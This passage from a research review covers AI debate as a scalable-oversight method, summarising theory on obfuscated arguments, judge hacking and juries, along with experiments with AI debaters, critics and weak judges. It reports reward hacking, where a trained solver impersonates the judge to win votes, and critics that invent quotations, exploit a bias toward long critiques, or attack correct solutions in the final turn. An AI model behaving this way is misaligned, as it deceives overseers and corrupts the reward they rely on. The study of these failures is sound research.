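The number of ratings is fixed but large. With the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step could require millions of ratings, even if an error in the ratings changed the final answer by no more than the size of that error. The theorem shows how the work required of people grows, but the amount of work would have to be far lower in practice.

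A greater limitation is that somebody must be able to write the full argument. For a large program, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works. An AI system may also have learned things for which no full argument exists, such as a pattern in millions of examples.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the shorter form of debate and give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

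1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, but one is wrong and neither model knows which. Bob gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right, which is fair given what they know. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and on average she can't, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with about as much computing as she uses.

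The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. If all 100 steps were right, a dishonest Bob could still give each one a 99 percent chance of being right, and an error of one percentage point would be too small for Alice to exploit. To be sure of winning, she needs what the paper calls a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For example, she might rely on 100 separate field trials when her conclusion needs only 60 of them to be sound. Bob could then defeat her only by rating many trials much too low, and she could pick one of those and prove him wrong.

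The protocol in effect puts the burden of proof on Alice, so a true claim loses if she can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer rejecting some true claims to accepting false ones, since the protocol cannot separate true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Their first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which they had corrected by July 2026.

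### A judge with predictable weaknesses

Both protocols end with a person judging something simple, and the proofs assume that judgment is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that such analyses define correctness by human judgment. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the judge is wrong about some questions. Irving and colleagues had already raised concerns about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs.

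Random mistakes do limited damage. If the judge misjudges 5 percent of hives by chance, Alice's lie about the extra dead hive succeeds 5 percent of the time. But suppose the judge always mistakes a certain kind of quiet hive for a dead one, and these make up the same 5 percent, or about 51 of the 1,024. Alice can then win every time by naming one of them as the extra dead hive, even though the judge is right about the other 95 percent. Bob correctly leads the judge to that hive, but the judge looks inside, thinks it is dead, and rules for Alice.

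In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called this *judge hacking* and asked for solutions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk. But if most jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding more of the same kind of juror doesn't help.

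The hives show how much depends on this. Suppose each juror misjudges 5 percent of them, and the majority decides:

| Jurors | Hives that fool the majority if blind spots are unrelated | If all jurors share the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 7 | 51 |
| 5 | 1 | 51 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 51 |

Alice needs only one such hive, so three jurors with unrelated blind spots give little protection. Seven jurors are usually enough for 1,024 hives, but with a million hives Alice would still have about 200 to choose from. A jury's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists a debater who picks the question, and larger disputes need larger or better juries.

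Unrelated blind spots may be hard to find. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-member juries of AI models and found that the best was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. People also share biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who gave written reasons sided with a debater using a biased argument 62 percent of the time.

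### Debaters compared with lawyers

Debate between AI systems avoids some of the problems of courts. In Philadelphia, a murder defendant's sentence depended heavily on which kind of lawyer he got. Two copies of one model have the same skill and, if the developers choose, the same information and amount of computation. Michael and colleagues add that long debates between models are far more feasible than long trials. The waste that worried Tullock still exists, but it is a waste of computing time instead of lawyers' working lives. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which no court can offer a litigant. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

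Copies, however, may overlook the same things. If a careful search finds a flaw 80 percent of the time, two searchers with unrelated weaknesses will both miss it in 4 percent of cases, while two with identical weaknesses will both miss it in 20 percent. The economic models mostly assume that the two sides search independently. Giving two copies opposite roles may lead them to look in different places, but it can't supply knowledge that neither has. If Alice gives a wrong answer in good faith and Bob makes the same mistake, nobody in the debate will correct it.

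The problem is worse if the judge is also a copy of the same model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies models trained against their own verdicts and finds that a model's opinion of an answer it has been shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. Using a different model or a person as the judge avoids exact duplication, but models with similar training data may still share many weaknesses.

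### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, training by debate helps make the system honest, provided that debate supplies a trustworthy reward. The case also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, convergence and exploration.

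Convergence means that training settles on the honest behaviour the theory predicts, instead of going in the circles Irving and colleagues describe. Exploration means that the models try enough strategies during training. Michael and colleagues explain that exploration could fail if developers practise only with models they have already trained to be helpful and honest, because the dishonest side may never discover its best tricks. A more capable model might find them later, when no honest debater has learned to answer them.

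A good score in debates does not by itself prove either assumption. Two weak debaters can produce a long run of correct verdicts because the liar is unskilled. To test exploration, developers would have to search for dishonest strategies that win, then see whether further training teaches the honest side to defeat them. Even then, the model may face situations after deployment unlike any in training. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to solve that problem, and they expected developers to need other methods alongside it.

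## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

Before relying on debate, a developer would want to know whether it helps judges reach better verdicts, and whether training models to win debates makes their answers more accurate or only more persuasive. Testing either requires questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge cannot. Researchers create this gap either by hiding a text from a capable judge or by using a judge that sees everything but is less capable than the debaters. The case for debate looks much stronger in experiments that hide the text.

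### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater defended each. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which she knew were genuine, but the quotations in one round could cover only about 2 percent of an average story. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates. When a single consultant argued for an answer picked at random, judges were right 74 percent of the time, and the sessions took longer.

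These conditions are close to the ones under which Milgrom and Roberts found that competition protects a naive judge. The quotations are hard evidence, both debaters can read the whole story, and each gains by supplying what the other leaves out. The judges' mistakes are also consistent with that finding. In debates, 46 percent of the mistakes arose because the honest debater missed a useful argument or quotation, which should happen less often with better debaters. In consultancies, 52 percent arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more successfully. But the comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the consultancies began months after the debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

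Later models debated better. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges did better with debates between AI models than with AI consultants, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training a model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be persuasive did not improve accuracy.

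*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, added mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate still beat consultancy, but it reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate's early success may therefore have come more from revealing hidden evidence than from helping the judge reason.

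### The consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer

The consultants in these early experiments were easy to beat. If a model can choose which answer to defend and picks the right one 90 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 90 percent of the time. If the experimenters make the model defend the wrong answer in half of all cases, her accuracy drops to 50 percent. A debate that gave her 80 percent accuracy would beat the consultant with assigned answers by 30 percentage points, but would still do 10 points worse than the consultant that could choose.

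In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, while in *assigned consultancy* the experimenters choose. Zhang and colleagues point out that the main studies of 2023 and 2024 found debate better than consultancy in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this design partly as a worst case and partly to make consultancy comparable to debate, where one side is always wrong.

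Judge accuracy can be misleading in open consultancy, where a single model chooses which answer to defend. A judge who approves every answer from a model that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, but her verdicts are useless for training because they reward right and wrong answers equally. Similarly, a regulator who licensed every pesticide would usually be right if most pesticides were safe, but licensing would give manufacturers no reason to keep them safe. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* also tested debate and consultancy with models that chose their own answers, and judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate.

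### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge could see everything. A model solved a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in a grid, then defended its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

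Because this critic is free to agree, it is more like a neutral expert reviewing one party's evidence than an advocate. A reader of the team's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this was only a more elaborate way of grading answers, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial.

They measured the judge with a score called macro-F1, the average of how well she identifies right answers and how well she identifies wrong ones. If 60 percent of solutions are right and she approves all of them, her accuracy is 60 percent but her score is only 37.5 out of 100. In the original study, from May 2026, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The team added mathematics in June:

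| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
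| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of these eight rows. But in mathematics, part of its advantage arose because all three judges scored lower after reading the author's defence than when they saw only the solution. The defence made them too ready to agree. In the gpt-oss row for mathematics, debate only made up for this loss. The critic raised scores by at least 14 points over the solution alone in the first three rows and by about 5 in the Qwen3.5-122B row for mathematics.

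Elasky and colleagues explain the original results by the *critic-judge gap*, how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the gap was about zero, so the critic had nothing useful to add. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate work.

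The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues examined a selection of correct verdicts and found that the judges in the three successful pairings had nearly always worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so 82 percent of the time after hearing a consultant but only 31 percent after a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. With only five pairings, the study cannot separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability.

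A critic with no advantage over the judge is like a beekeeper who knows no more about the pesticide than the regulator does. Similarly, Block and colleagues found that adversarial questioning among people did better only when the opponent knew something related to the hidden fact. In the AI experiment, however, the critic's advantage was its ability to find a mistake in a solution the judge could also see, not knowledge of a hidden fact.

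Even the better judges may have relied on the critic too much. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In programming, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's success rate was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because problems the critic gets wrong are probably hard for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed opinion without checking it. If so, a developer would need some other reason to trust the critic.

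Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings of the original study, adding rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. In programming, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. With a critic, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right ones stayed about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

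The reader who questioned the critic's role also questioned the use of macro-F1, which favours judges who split their verdicts evenly. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves a random half scores 50, while one who approves a random 90 percent scores about 40, though both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still significant gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five rows.

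The judge's ability matters in other experiments too. In the debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge's results improved with its general ability, while the debaters' results stayed flat because equally strong opponents offset each other's gains. Elasky and colleagues report that, of the four kinds of oversight in that study, debate did best for a given difference in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised model got stronger.

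### Training against a critic

These results show how debate works with existing models, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tested this on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

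In the simplest version, the model played Alice and wrote a solution, and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the vote. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after peaking.

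That peak was 74.7 percent with Bob and 72.6 percent without him. The difference is small, but it closes almost half the gap to the 77.3 percent that the model reached when the researchers rewarded it for true answers. It matters more that the accuracy lasted, because in a subject without known answers, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training.

Bob's decision-based reward affected his behavior more than his instructions did. In most of the debate runs, his instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm Alice's solution if it was right. He often did so early in training, but conceding lost him votes, and by the end he rarely conceded, whichever instructions he had received. The rewards also outweighed Alice's instructions. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction because solving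 the problem was an easier way to win.

The researchers saw no clear sign of the circular training that Irving and colleagues had feared, but they had to limit the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

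They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob began bluffing by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge could see the solution, but that offers little protection if a judge doesn't check the quotations against it.

Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable, much as redirect examination does in Fluet and Lanzi's model, but it had not helped the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win, so there was less bluffing to expose.

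In another test, the researchers trained Bob using true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, because the judge was hard to persuade or too inconsistent to learn from.

### When the critic wins unfairly

The DeepMind study contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained less capable models on easier mathematics problems. The models' solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with spurious objections. In longer debates, it would first agree with a solution and then attack it in the final turn, when no reply was possible.

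Solutions can improve even while the verdicts get worse. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80 percent of right solutions and 95 percent of wrong ones. A right solution then wins 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent, so the solver's expected reward is four times as high when it is right. A developer who wants better solutions might accept such a judge, but someone who has to act on the verdicts could not.

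It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. The main results cover 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

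In programming, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best made them less accurate. With a critic added, the same selection made them more accurate. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Replies to the critic improved accuracy in programming and puzzles but reduced it in formal proofs.

The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference in methods may explain the conflicting results. Choosing the best of a few dozen solutions can't produce a trick that the model would almost never try, whereas training can gradually build one up and apply it to every problem. A fixed critic may therefore cope with selection but not with training. Arcadia Alignment also says that a trained critic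 might start to help under stronger optimization, and that its sample was too noisy to rule out small effects.

More elaborate protocols have had less success so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a model in the prover-estimator version of debate, and it learned to exploit weaknesses or produced uninformative debates. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what a model can learn through training, but their model had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

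### Judges who start out wrong

Developers would eventually want debate to help people, who bring their own beliefs to it. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 human decisions on ten scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, which would make them more likely to accept a false claim about American policy on such aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true claim and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges had no certified quotations, unlike the readers of Michael and colleagues' debates.

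The share of judges who chose the right claim rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a consultant, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not.

The debate result looks less secure on its own. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. Because this group started below one half, it would probably have improved even if everyone had answered at random the second time, and 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about 9 percent of the time. The consultancy group also started higher. A separate group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, provides some support. Its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate, although the increase was not statistically significant after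 correction for multiple tests. Across the two debate groups, about 61 percent of the verdicts after the debate were right, which is unlikely to be luck.

In theory, these judges should have learned nothing, since both debaters could say anything without penalty. But real readers may notice that one argument is more coherent, as Boudreau and McCubbins's students apparently did. Still, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, no type of reasoning protected judges from biased arguments, although those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to decide more accurately. The number of judges in each category was small.

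Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

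Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be misled by it. The human judges had much more room to improve, so the results do not show that people are generally better judges of debate than AI models.

To approximate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold false beliefs. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given these instructions from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. These judges are an imperfect substitute for sincerely mistaken people, because a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may simply be following its instructions.

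They also tested juries. When they combined the human judges' votes in small groups and weighted them by confidence, the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the case added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

Panels of AI judges benefited more from using different models than from adding judges. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the verdicts. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lowered it. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.
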